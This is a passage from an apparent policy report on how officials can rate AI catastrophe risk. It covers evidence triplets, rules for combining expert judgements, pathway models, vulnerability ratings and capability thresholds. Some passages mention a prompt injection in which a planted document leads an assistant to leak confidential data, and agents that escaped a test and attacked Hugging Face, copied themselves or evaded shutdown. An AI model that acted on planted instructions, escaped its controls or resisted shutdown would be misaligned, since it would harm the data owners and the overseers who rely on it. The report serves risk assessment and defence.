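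An expert's 25% chance of an AI catastrophe could likewise mean several things. The triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] means the expert has all the relevant evidence, and three-quarters of it is against a catastrophe. The triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] means the expert knows almost nothing, and the little evidence available is mostly against a catastrophe. Lohn adds that some people may say "25% probability" when they mean 25% belief with no evidence against, or [0.25, 0, 0.75].

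### The sceptics and the concerned

Lohn applies the triplets to a real disagreement about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. One group of forecasters put it at 0.1% and another at 25%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had brought the two groups together for eight weeks in April and May 2023 for their paper *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, whom the researchers found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the study's funder. The researchers deliberately chose people who disagreed strongly, so the medians don't represent forecasters or AI experts in general. A catastrophe counted as existential if humanity died out or suffered a collapse lasting at least a million years.

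Lohn shows that the two groups could have exactly the same belief in a catastrophe:

| Group | Triplet | Belief | Probability, *C*/(*C* + *N*) | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 25% | 99.85% |

With these triplets, the groups would agree about the case for a catastrophe, even though one probability is 250 times the other. They would disagree about the case against it and about how much they didn't know.

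This is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the forecasters for triplets. Lohn thinks their beliefs probably differed, judging by the reasons they gave. The concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

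Lohn also suggests that imprecise vocabulary causes some of the disagreement about AI risk. But Rosenberg and colleagues found little sign of confusion between these two groups, who could summarise each other's arguments well. By the end, their medians had moved only to 0.12% and 20%. New evidence might not bring them much closer either. One of the best questions the researchers found was whether testers would report by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, they expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2.

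The groups' longer-term forecasts were closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within a thousand years AI would do severe harm to humanity, including large falls in population or well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when the harm would come, which a triplet for a single date can't show.

### Combining two experts

Officials usually consult more than one expert, so they need a way to combine triplets. Lohn imagines two experts, A and B, who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. An official first has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

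If they are all ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The official multiplies each part of A's triplet by each part of B's:

- Both experts are certain of a catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.
- A is certain and B doesn't know: 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12.
- B is certain and A doesn't know: 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17.
- Neither knows: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.

The first three products support a catastrophe, so the combined belief is their sum, 0.32. Plausibility is 1 because neither expert has any evidence against one. The combined belief is higher than either expert's alone because each contributes separate evidence of a catastrophe.

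If the remainders are instead certainty that no catastrophe will occur, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Now the experts can contradict each other:

- They agree on a catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.
- They agree on no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
- They contradict each other: (0.15 × 0.8) + (0.85 × 0.2) = 0.29.

*Dempster's rule* discards the 0.29 and divides the other two products by the remaining 0.71. The combined triplet is [0.042, 0.958, 0], so belief and plausibility are both 0.042. *Yager's rule* treats the 0.29 as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], so belief is 0.03 and plausibility is 0.32.

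Dempster's rule assumes both sources are sound, so a contradiction between them can't be real and the official can ignore it. But under Yager's rule, a contradiction means the official knows less than the experts' confidence suggested.

Lohn also considers an official who trusts each expert only 30%. The official multiplies *C* and *N* by 0.3 and moves the rest to ignorance, so A's triplet becomes [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and B's becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. With so little confidence in either expert, their assessments barely conflict, and the two rules give nearly the same result.

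| What the official assumes | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | either | 0.32 | 1 |
| The rest is certainty against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The rest is certainty against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty against, but experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty against, but experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

If two experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 15% and 20% and assign no weight to ignorance, Dempster's rule combines their estimates into 4.2%, which is lower than either. In this case the rule gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem with a starting probability of 50%. Both estimates are below 50%, so each counts as evidence against a catastrophe, and combining them lowers the figure further.

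A starting point of 50% is very high for a catastrophe. Suppose both experts started at 1%, and separate evidence then raised A to 15% and B to 20%. A's evidence multiplied the odds by about 17.5 (from 1:99 to 15:85), and B's multiplied them by 24.75 (from 1:99 to 20:80). Applying both multipliers to the original odds gives about 4.4:1, or 81%. An official who combines experts' probabilities therefore has to know where each expert started, which a triplet doesn't include.

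### When the experts have read the same papers

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If ten experts are each 20% certain of a catastrophe only because they read the same alarming article, each has the triplet [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Combining all ten gives a belief of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, although the article is their only evidence.

For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests *logarithmic pooling*. With two equally weighted experts, the official multiplies their figures for each part of the triplet, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to one. For the two experts who are 30% reliable, this gives a belief of 0.052, between their individual figures of 0.045 and 0.06. But real experts share only some of their evidence, so neither method fits them exactly.

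Dempster's rule can also give strange results when experts strongly disagree. Sentz and Ferson describe an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, and multiplying their probabilities for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 and rescales, making the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely. An official who used the rule to combine two experts' opinions on which AI system had caused an outage could get an equally absurd answer.

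Yager's rule gives the tumour a belief of 0.0001 and counts the rest as ignorance. That is more cautious, but it ignores how strongly each doctor favoured a particular diagnosis. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares several alternatives on a milder version of the example, with 90% and 10% in place of 99% and 1%. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade's rule assigns 81% to "one of the two main diagnoses" and only 1% to the diagnosis the doctors shared.

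The paradox also depends on each doctor ruling out the other's diagnosis. If each gave the other's diagnosis 1% and lowered their own to 98%, Dempster's rule would give meningitis and concussion about 49.7% each and the tumour 0.5%. An official can therefore avoid the worst results by never recording a zero without proof. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that adjusting for the experts' reliability doesn't solve the underlying problem, because there is no theoretical way to decide in advance whether to trust the rule's result.

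### Turning a triplet into a probability

The earlier table of sceptics and concerned forecasters used Lohn's formula for probability, *C*/(*C* + *N*). The formula leaves out ignorance, which amounts to assuming that the unknown evidence would divide in the same proportions as the known evidence. For the die, this would mean that one in three of the unseen sides has a star.

Someone could instead divide the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which makes the probability *C* + *I*/2. This often gives a very different result.

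| Triplet | *C*/(*C* + *N*) | Ignorance divided equally |
|---|---|---|
| The die, [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 33% | 42% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 50% |
| Sceptics, [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.1% | 25% |
| Concerned, [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 25% | 50% |
| Expert A with no evidence against, [0.15, 0, 0.85] | 100% | 57.5% |

Lohn's formula is reasonable for the die, where half the sides are visible. The triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] is more like a thousand-sided die with four sides visible, one with a star and three blank. Few people would be confident that a quarter of the other 996 sides had stars. In the last row, the formula turns slight evidence for a catastrophe into certainty because it ignores what the expert doesn't know.

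Dividing the ignorance equally isn't right either, because it gives a 50% chance to any event nobody knows anything about, including an invented one. Converting a triplet to a probability requires a further assumption about the missing evidence. Under one such assumption, the 250-fold disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned shrinks to a factor of two. The claim that the two groups can hold equal beliefs and still make such different forecasts therefore depends on the triplets and on the formula used to convert them.

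### Pearl's objections

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on reasoning with probabilities, had a more basic objection. *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1990) interprets belief as the probability that the evidence is enough to *prove* a proposition. Someone making a decision usually needs the probability that the proposition is true, which can be very different.

In Pearl's example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter will toss a coin to guess which. Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Whatever is in the sandwich, Paul has a 50% chance of winning. But his belief in winning is zero, because neither result of the toss would prove that Peter was right. If Paul learns what is in the sandwich, whether ham or turkey, his belief rises to 50%, because one result of the toss would now prove Peter right.

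So Paul's belief will go up whatever he learns. If he based his decisions on belief, he would pay to find out what was in the sandwich, even though the answer couldn't affect his chances. A department that bought protection whenever its belief in a threat passed some level could make the same mistake by paying for a study that would raise that belief whatever it found.

Pearl also shows that the gap between belief and plausibility, which is meant to represent ignorance, can close while relevant facts are still unknown. In his example, one of three prisoners is guilty, each with a probability of 1/3. A jailer who knows which one tells prisoner 1 that prisoner 2 is innocent. If prisoner 1 is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how the jailer would choose. The probability that prisoner 1 is guilty could therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule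 nevertheless gives his guilt a belief and a plausibility of exactly 1/2, which leaves no gap.

Lohn also quotes Pearl's more favourable remark that belief and plausibility are a rich language for describing evidence. Pearl thought they were most naturally used to record what someone's evidence shows before converting it into an ordinary probability update. An expert who says "I think this will happen, but I'm only 20% sure" usually wants the listener to take the possibility more seriously. By Pearl's conversion, the triplet [0.2, 0, 0.8] multiplies the odds by 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25. An official who had put the chance at 1% would therefore raise it to about 1.25%, rather than to 20% as they would if they took "20% sure" as a probability.

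### Whether a range of probabilities is enough

A supporter of ordinary probability can describe the die without belief or plausibility. Since the three unseen sides may have anything from no stars to three, the chance of a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. These limits are the same as the belief and plausibility, and the range shows the ignorance just as well. In *Understanding Evidential Reasoning*, Ruspini, Lowrance and Strat (1992) similarly defend evidence theory against its critics by interpreting it as classical probability with intervals for what people don't know.

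Lohn objects that belief and plausibility don't always work as limits on a probability when experts conflict. This is true of the combined figures, but an official can still ask each expert for a range and report the disagreement. That seems simpler in most cases, and it avoids choosing between Dempster's and Yager's rules for combining the ranges.

A range is also easy to use in a decision. In the earlier example of a manual backup, preparing was worthwhile if the chance of sudden AI development was above 0.56%, so it would be worthwhile at every value in a range of 2–40%. But a range of 0.05–99.85%, like the one for the concerned group's triplet, includes values on both sides of that threshold. The official would have to gather more evidence, choose a figure within the range, or use a rule such as minimax regret.

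Officials should be particularly careful with plausibility, because even an imaginary disaster has a plausibility of 100% if there is no evidence for or against it. Lohn expects that "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" may encourage stronger AI policy, but a ranking by plausibility would put the least understood risks first, even if they were far-fetched.

There is also little evidence that people can estimate belief and plausibility accurately. Forecasters can check their probabilities, since about 20% of the events they rate at 20% should happen. A belief of 20% with a plausibility of 90%, read as a range, is much harder to prove wrong because it would fit any rate from 20% to 90%. Lohn accepts that belief and plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. But he thinks they could be more accurate if it is easier to judge an expert's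 reliability than the truth of what the expert says. He expects little data to support either view because there have been so few catastrophes.

Lohn wants officials to keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, and then to ask how strong the evidence is for it and how strong the evidence is against it. This advice doesn't depend on the mathematics. An expert can answer both evidence questions in plain words, and the answers would show what could change the estimate, which a single probability doesn't.

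### Confidence scales and strength of knowledge

Many assessors use a simpler rating with two parts, a likelihood and a label for the evidence. The best-known example is the IPCC's 2010 guidance, which has authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. They combine the two into one of five levels of *confidence*, from very low to very high. These levels are separate from the IPCC's probability words, such as "unlikely", which readers often misjudge.

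An IPCC author can express medium confidence in a finding without giving its probability. When authors do give a likelihood, readers can normally assume that confidence is high or very high unless told otherwise. People assessing AI risk could use the same approach. They could say that a model "probably can" find unknown software flaws, with high confidence because several laboratories have tested it, and decline to give a likelihood for a resulting national emergency.

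Readers could easily confuse the two scales, since "low confidence that AI will disable the power grid" sounds like "AI probably won't disable the power grid". Authors can reduce this risk by attaching the confidence level to the estimate instead of the event, as in "we put the chance at 1–5%, but have low confidence in this estimate".

Terje Aven, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, takes the idea further. Lohn quotes him as writing that "probability has to be removed from the definition of risk" and that uncertainty should replace it. In Aven's approach, assessors can still give probabilities, but they also rate the *strength of knowledge* behind them. They consider whether:

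- the assumptions are reasonable;
- there are plenty of relevant, reliable data;
- experts broadly agree;
- people understand the process well enough to model it.

Knowledge is strong if all four conditions hold, and weak if one or more clearly does not. Knowledge about a national power outage in Great Britain would probably be rated between the two, because there are no data on such an outage but engineers understand how grids fail. Knowledge about loss of control over AI would probably be rated weak. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe depend on debatable assumptions, and the median forecasts of the sceptical and concerned groups still differed by a factor of about 170 after eight weeks of discussion.

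The confidence ratings in the UK register serve a similar purpose and don't require evidence theory. Unlike a triplet, a label such as "weak" doesn't show whether the missing evidence is for or against. It also gives no rule for choosing between a strongly supported 1% risk and a weakly supported 5% one. The correction for flawed arguments instead includes the doubt in the probability, so the official gets a single number to act on but can't see how much of it comes from doubt.

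### The American assessment of 2024

RAND's 2024 assessment for the US government rated the evidence separately from the likelihood for AI and five other threats. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate the assessment.

Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, give a likelihood where they can and describe the quality of the evidence separately.

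| Threat | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | deeply uncertain, depends on human decisions | little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Asteroids and comets | city-sized devastation about every 100 years, global devastation about every 10 million | geological record and astronomical observations |
| Nuclear war | estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
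| Climate change | under 1% for warming above 4°C | good near-term temperature forecasts, weaker for later decades |
| Pandemics | no figure, but human behaviour raises it | strong for natural pandemics, little for laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens |
| Supervolcanoes | about once every 15,000 years | clear evidence that they occur, less on when, where and with what global effects |

AI has the weakest evidence of the six, because even the theoretical modelling is poor. For nuclear war, scientists know a great deal about what the weapons do, but estimates of how likely anyone is to use them cover almost the whole scale. A supervolcanic eruption has about a 0.2% chance of happening in 30 years at the stated rate, but its effect on the world is much less clear. A single evidence rating for each threat would hide these differences, so assessors should rate the evidence for likelihood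 and severity separately.

The six threats also overlap. Willis and colleagues describe one of AI's main dangers as that it could make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change worse. They also include threats to social systems and critical infrastructure, and the possibility that humans lose their power to AI. They expect the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay the same or fall over the next decade, and the risk from the other four to rise. They are too uncertain about AI to estimate the size of the change with any confidence.

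The assessment's summary chart compares the quality of the evidence with the geographic extent of the harm, rather than placing the threats on a likelihood-and-severity matrix. It shows AI's effects on existing risks separately from an artificial general intelligence with the wrong goals. The chart helps officials see where they need research, but not which threat deserves the most money, because they could have excellent evidence about a risk that hardly matters.

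Willis and colleagues based their recommendations on the quality of the evidence. They advise governments to develop plans and strategies where assessments have adequate evidence, fund research that would reduce uncertainty, and adapt their planning to uncertainty that research can't remove. Astronomers can reduce uncertainty about asteroids by searching for more of them, but no amount of research will reliably reveal what a political leader will decide in a future nuclear crisis. AI involves both kinds of uncertainty, because researchers can test models but can't observe how companies and governments will use later ones.

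The advice is less convincing for AI emergencies. Willis and colleagues list several ways to prevent harm from AI, including human oversight of high-risk decisions, monitoring after release, the ability to withdraw or change a system, and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. But they describe response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI because the pathways and outcomes are so uncertain.

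Governments already plan for consequences that different emergencies share, such as the loss of a critical service, without knowing the cause. Planners also know more than they did in 2024 about how agent incidents can happen, because they have a detailed example in the attack on Hugging Face. The UK's programme for responding to agent incidents can start from that example even though the likelihood of a much worse incident remains unknown.

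## Rating pathways, vulnerabilities and capability thresholds

Officials who can't judge how likely an AI disaster is can rate things they know more about, such as each step between an AI capability and the harm it might do, or how vulnerable a country or service is. They can also set a capability level at which developers must add safeguards, without first estimating the chance of a disaster.

### Mapping the route from capability to harm

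Nuclear engineers use *probabilistic risk assessment* to estimate the chance of a meltdown, because there have been too few meltdowns to give a reliable frequency. They break a meltdown down into the smaller failures that would lead to it. The first large-scale example was the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). Its analysts gave each smaller failure a probability, then combined the probabilities according to which failures had to occur together to cause a meltdown.

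The method works best when people can list in advance the ways a system might fail. This is feasible for a reactor, whose parts and their failure rates are known, but much harder for a general-purpose AI system, because nobody can take it apart in the same way and people keep finding new uses for it.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, changed the method to suit such systems. Their assessors begin with a taxonomy of hazards that has four main categories:

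- capabilities, or what the system can do, such as planning;
- domain knowledge, such as what it knows about biology or software flaws;
- affordances, meaning its tools, access and surroundings, such as an internet connection;
- impact domains, meaning the people, institutions and ecosystems it could harm.

Each category divides into smaller ones, down to individual hazards. Assessors take one item at a time and ask what could go wrong if it reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. They consider harm the system could cause by succeeding at something dangerous or by failing at something useful. In more thorough assessments, they also look at pairs of items because one can make another more dangerous. For example, detailed knowledge of software flaws is more dangerous in a system with access to other people's computers.

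Assessors then write a pathway for each hazard. In one example, a company lets an AI assistant add outside documents to its knowledge base. An attacker supplies a document with hidden instructions. When the assistant later retrieves the document to answer a routine question, the instructions lead it to send confidential data to the attacker. Assessors trace pathways forwards from a capability and backwards from a harm, because working in one direction can reveal steps they missed in the other.

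Finally, they rate each pathway's likelihood within a chosen period, such as one year or five. Levels 8 to 1 are each a factor of ten apart, running from a chance of 10–100% down to between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. There are six levels of severity, starting at one death or $10 million in damage. A table converts each pair of ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9. This is part of it:

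| Likelihood | 20+ deaths | 700+ deaths | 40,000+ deaths | 3.5 million+ deaths | 500 million+ deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–100% | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.1–1% | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

These scales handle rare catastrophes much better than the UK's bands do. Multiplying the UK scores ranked the earlier risk A (a 20% chance of 200 deaths) above risk B (a 0.1% chance of 10 million). On these scales, A gets a risk level of 5 and B gets 7 (or 6, because 0.1% is on the boundary between two likelihood levels).

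The scale still has a gap at the bottom. Likelihood level 1 stops at 1 in 100 million, and level 0 doesn't start until 1 in a trillion. Suppose a disaster would kill 500 million people and an assessor puts its chance at 1 in a billion. No likelihood level is correct, and the disaster's risk level would be 6 if the assessor chose level 1 but 0 if they chose level 0.

A report card shows the results as the highest risk level for each group of hazards. If assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the team uses the highest estimate. This keeps a well-argued minority view from being averaged out, but it also pushes the results upwards. Because the report card shows only the maximum, a system with one pathway at level 6 gets the same rating as a system with fifty. Readers have to consult a separate matrix to see how many pathways there are.

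### Why the steps can't simply be multiplied

To estimate a pathway's likelihood, assessors estimate its steps. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified formula:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

The second term is the chance of misuse if the capability exists. It is easy to forget this condition and estimate each step by itself, which can give a badly wrong answer.

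In this hypothetical four-step chain, someone uses AI to disable an essential service within two years. All the figures are invented. AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly, and at either speed the four steps are independent of one another.

| Step | AI advances quickly | AI advances slowly | Simple average | Given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access: an attacker obtains a capable model | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
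| Intent: the attacker decides to target the service | 35% | 5% | 20% | 32% |
| Successful use: the model breaks in | 55% | 5% | 30% | 54% |
| Failed defence: staff can't keep the service running | 19% | 1% | 10% | 19% |
| All four | 3.3% | 0.00025% | 0.3% | 1.6% |

An official who asked a different expert about each step might get estimates of 50%, 20%, 30% and 10%, and multiply them to get 0.3%. The correct figure is 1.6%, over five times as high. If an attacker has obtained a capable model, AI has probably advanced quickly, which makes every later step more likely. On the UK register, this mistake would lower the likelihood score from 3 to 2. It could also lead the official to reject a manual backup that is worth buying at any likelihood above 0.6%.

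Dependence can also lower the total. If fast progress made governments so watchful that intent fell to 5%, while slow progress left it at 35%, the averages would stay the same but the correct total would be about 0.24%.

Errors in the individual estimates also multiply. If each of the four averages could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the product could be anywhere from 0.02% to 4.8%, which covers three of the register's five bands.

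A *Bayesian network* can account for dependence between events. It is a diagram of which events influence which, with probabilities for each event under different conditions. Jackson and colleagues say such networks can represent connections that simpler models miss, but that experts struggle to provide reliable numbers for them. The last step may be the hardest to estimate, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls the evidence on how well controls work for frontier AI "severely limited".

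A more serious problem is that a chain covers only the route somebody thought of. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no human attacker behind them, so a model that required human intent would have assigned that breach a probability of zero. Adding a second chain for agents that act unprompted, with an independent 1% chance, would raise the total in the example from 1.6% to about 2.6%. But nobody knows how many other chains are missing, and *Dark Speculation* (2025) discusses the difficulty of anticipating every plausible pathway as a major limit on regulating advanced AI by risk. The total should therefore be read as the likelihood of the listed pathways, which may be well below the likelihood of the harm.

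### Published models of cyber and biological attacks

Researchers have begun to apply this kind of modelling to AI, with more success in cyber security than in biology. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by the research organisation SaferAI, estimates the yearly economic damage from each of nine kinds of attack by combining the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. Because these factors multiply, small increases in each can greatly increase the total. If AI raised all four by half, expected damage would be about five times as high (1.5⁴).

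The team first estimated what the risk would be without AI, using past attacks and intelligence on cyber threats. Nine cyber security experts then estimated how AI would change one kind of attack, given a model's scores on two hacking benchmarks. For the other kinds, the team used AI models in place of the experts, and one human expert checked the models' answers for implausible ones.

In seven of the nine cases, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of the time than without it. No single factor explained the increase. The simulated experts closely matched the human ones on probabilities but often gave lower estimates for quantities, such as the number of attackers. The human experts also disagreed with each other much more about quantities than about probabilities. SaferAI's team recommends against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, and says their main value is in helping experts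 see exactly where they disagree.

In biology, *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) rates the instructions an AI model writes. A program compares each step with 20 similar examples to predict its chance of working. The researchers multiply these chances and weight each simulated success by the expected casualties, based on historical data on comparable weapons. They tried the method on an open-source model with reduced safeguards.

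The score therefore depends mainly on how good the written instructions are. Someone would still have to carry them out, and in the 2025 laboratory trial only about one beginner in 20 completed the three core tasks, with or without AI. Multiplying the steps also treats them as independent, although a person who can do one difficult procedure can probably do the next.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) defines risk as the number of attacks a year, times the chance of success, times the harm from each success. For biological weapons, it develops only the chance of success and gives no figures for the other two, so it can't produce an expected number of casualties. It shows that if AI doubled the chance of getting past an early barrier that depended on information, the chance of completing the whole chain of steps would also double, even if the physical barriers stayed the same. Automated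 laboratories could weaken some of the physical barriers too.

Outsiders can check a pathway model if its developers publish the steps, probabilities and reasons. Wisakanto and colleagues require assessors to record all of these, but acknowledge that outside assessors may lack access to important details of commercial systems. Their workbook was still in early testing when they described it. Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators could require developers to build the models, have independent experts audit them, and compare the results with limits set in advance. The auditors would need an agreed standard, which Jackson and colleagues say does not exist.

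### Rating weaknesses instead of threats

A hospital may have no idea how likely AI agents are to attack it, but it can test whether its staff could work for a day without computers. This is the appeal of rating vulnerability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a report funded by the Future of Life Institute, applies a formula that is common in American national security:

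Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

*Threat* means the people or systems that could do harm, and their intentions and abilities. *Vulnerability* means the weaknesses that would let them succeed, and *consequence* means the harm that would follow. Likelihood on a risk matrix combines threat and vulnerability, so separating them shows whether a risk is high because there are many attackers or because defences are poor. Vaccination against polio, for example, greatly reduced people's vulnerability without eliminating the virus.

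AI could affect all three terms by giving attackers new abilities, making the systems people rely on harder to understand, and leaving less time to contain a failure. The Federation of American Scientists also notes that a vulnerability can turn into a threat when weak oversight lets an AI system escape control. This is roughly what happened in the Hugging Face attack, where the agents endangered another company only after they had escaped their test.

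The formula is a heuristic, as the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges, partly because attackers adapt. Suppose two hospitals each have a 50% chance of failing to stop an attack, and an attacker will choose one of them. If one hospital improves its defences and cuts that chance to 10%, the overall chance of a successful attack appears to fall to 30%, the average of the two. But if the attacker can tell which hospital is weaker and targets it, the chance stays at 50%.

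A vulnerability rating is most useful for comparing defences against the same threat. Suppose an attack on a hospital would have a 60% chance of shutting it down, and a shutdown would cost £20 million. Offline backups would lower this chance to 20% and cost £2 million. Isolating the network would lower it to 40% and cost £500,000. If *t* is the chance of an attack, backups prevent an expected loss of £8 million × *t*, and isolating the network prevents £4 million × *t*. Isolating the network therefore prevents twice as much expected loss per pound spent, whatever *t* is.

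The hospital still needs to know *t* to decide whether to buy anything. Isolating the network pays for itself only if the chance of an attack is above 12.5%, and buying the backups alone pays for itself only if that chance is above 25%. A health minister choosing between cyber defences and flood barriers would also need to know how likely each disaster was.

A matrix that plots vulnerability against severity has the same problem. It can't rank threats, because it leaves out likelihood. It would let officials include loss of control over AI without arguing about how likely that is, and it would draw attention to the worst gaps in a country's defences. But a large asteroid would also be in the top corner, because few countries could do anything about one and the damage would be enormous. A devastating cyber attack might be in the same cell, although it could happen next year and a global asteroid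 disaster happens about once in 10 million years.

Vulnerability ratings therefore make sense for weaknesses that expose a system to several threats. A hospital that can't operate with paper records is at risk from AI agents, ordinary criminals, faulty software updates and power failures. Officials can justify fixing that weakness without knowing which threat will come first. They would have less reason to pay for a defence that works only against one unlikely kind of AI system.

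Preparedness ratings have similar uses and limits. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses 22 indicators in six areas to examine how ready 24 countries are to govern advanced AI. According to the report, it isn't a ranking and uses only public information up to the end of August 2026. Outsiders can therefore check the ratings easily, but a published plan may never have been practised, and a government may keep its best preparations secret. An exercise or a simulated attack is better evidence, although usually only the organisation concerned and its inspectors see the results.

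### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

A town can decide to close its flood gates whenever the river reaches a certain height, without calculating the chance of a flood each time. AI developers use capability thresholds in much the same way, adding safeguards when tests show that a model has reached one.

In some industries, regulators set limits on the risk itself. Wisakanto and colleagues cite aviation, where the chance of a catastrophic failure may have to be below one in a billion per flight hour. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that these limits are difficult to set for rare, extreme events, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, because nobody has reliable estimates of the risk. Instead, developers often use trials that measure how much AI helps people.

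OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and it then needs adequate safeguards before release. It reaches Critical if it could open up new routes to severe harm, and it then needs safeguards during development as well. OpenAI sets these thresholds only for dangers that meet several conditions, one of which is that the company considers them plausible. This requires a rough judgement of likelihood, which the company makes once, when it chooses what to track.

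Anthropic also has thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it has loosened its commitments about what to do when a model reaches them. Its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the version introduced that February dropped this promise, and that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published risk reports and plans for improving safety.

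OpenAI's framework has a comparable exception that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards. So for both companies, what happens at a threshold depends partly on what competitors do. This has some logic, since a pause by one developer does little good if another releases an equally dangerous model a month later. But the safeguards could also weaken during a race, when people may need them most.

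Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, each developer defines its own *systemic risk tiers* for dangers such as cyber attacks and loss of control, rather than using a common scale. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The tiers must be measurable and based on a model's capabilities, though developers can also take into account its tendencies or estimates of the risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

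| | OpenAI | Anthropic | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the levels | the company | the company | each developer, within the Code's rules |
| What they measure | capability | capability | capability, optionally with tendencies or risk estimates |
| What follows | safeguards before release, and at Critical during development too | safeguards and risk reports, with a weaker commitment to pause | the developer proceeds only if it judges the risk acceptable |
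| Who can check | internal reviewers, and outsiders where the company allows | internal reviewers, and outsiders where the company allows | the EU's AI Office, and in many cases independent evaluators |

Under the Code, developers must also allow a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin is sensible because tests can rarely rule out an ability, so a result of "threshold reached" is usually stronger evidence than "threshold not reached".

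A threshold also turns a matter of degree into a yes or no. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements could be true, but an official who heard only the second might think the model posed little risk.

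Even a capability threshold that works perfectly doesn't show how much protection is enough. Touzet and colleagues point out that capabilities are sources of risk and a test score is only one of the inputs a risk model needs. Suppose a regulator will tolerate a 0.01% annual chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and a newly capable model would raise that chance to 1% without safeguards. The safeguards would need to prevent 99% of such attacks. Safeguards that prevented only 90% would leave the chance at 0.1%, ten times the limit. A developer that knows only that its model has crossed the threshold can't tell whether its safeguards are sufficient.

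Some developers have published pathway models to support their thresholds, but these can be incomplete. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 31% for its risk modelling. It praised the company for publishing the steps that lead to a biological or chemical weapon, but criticised it for covering only one pathway and for not publishing full models of other dangers.

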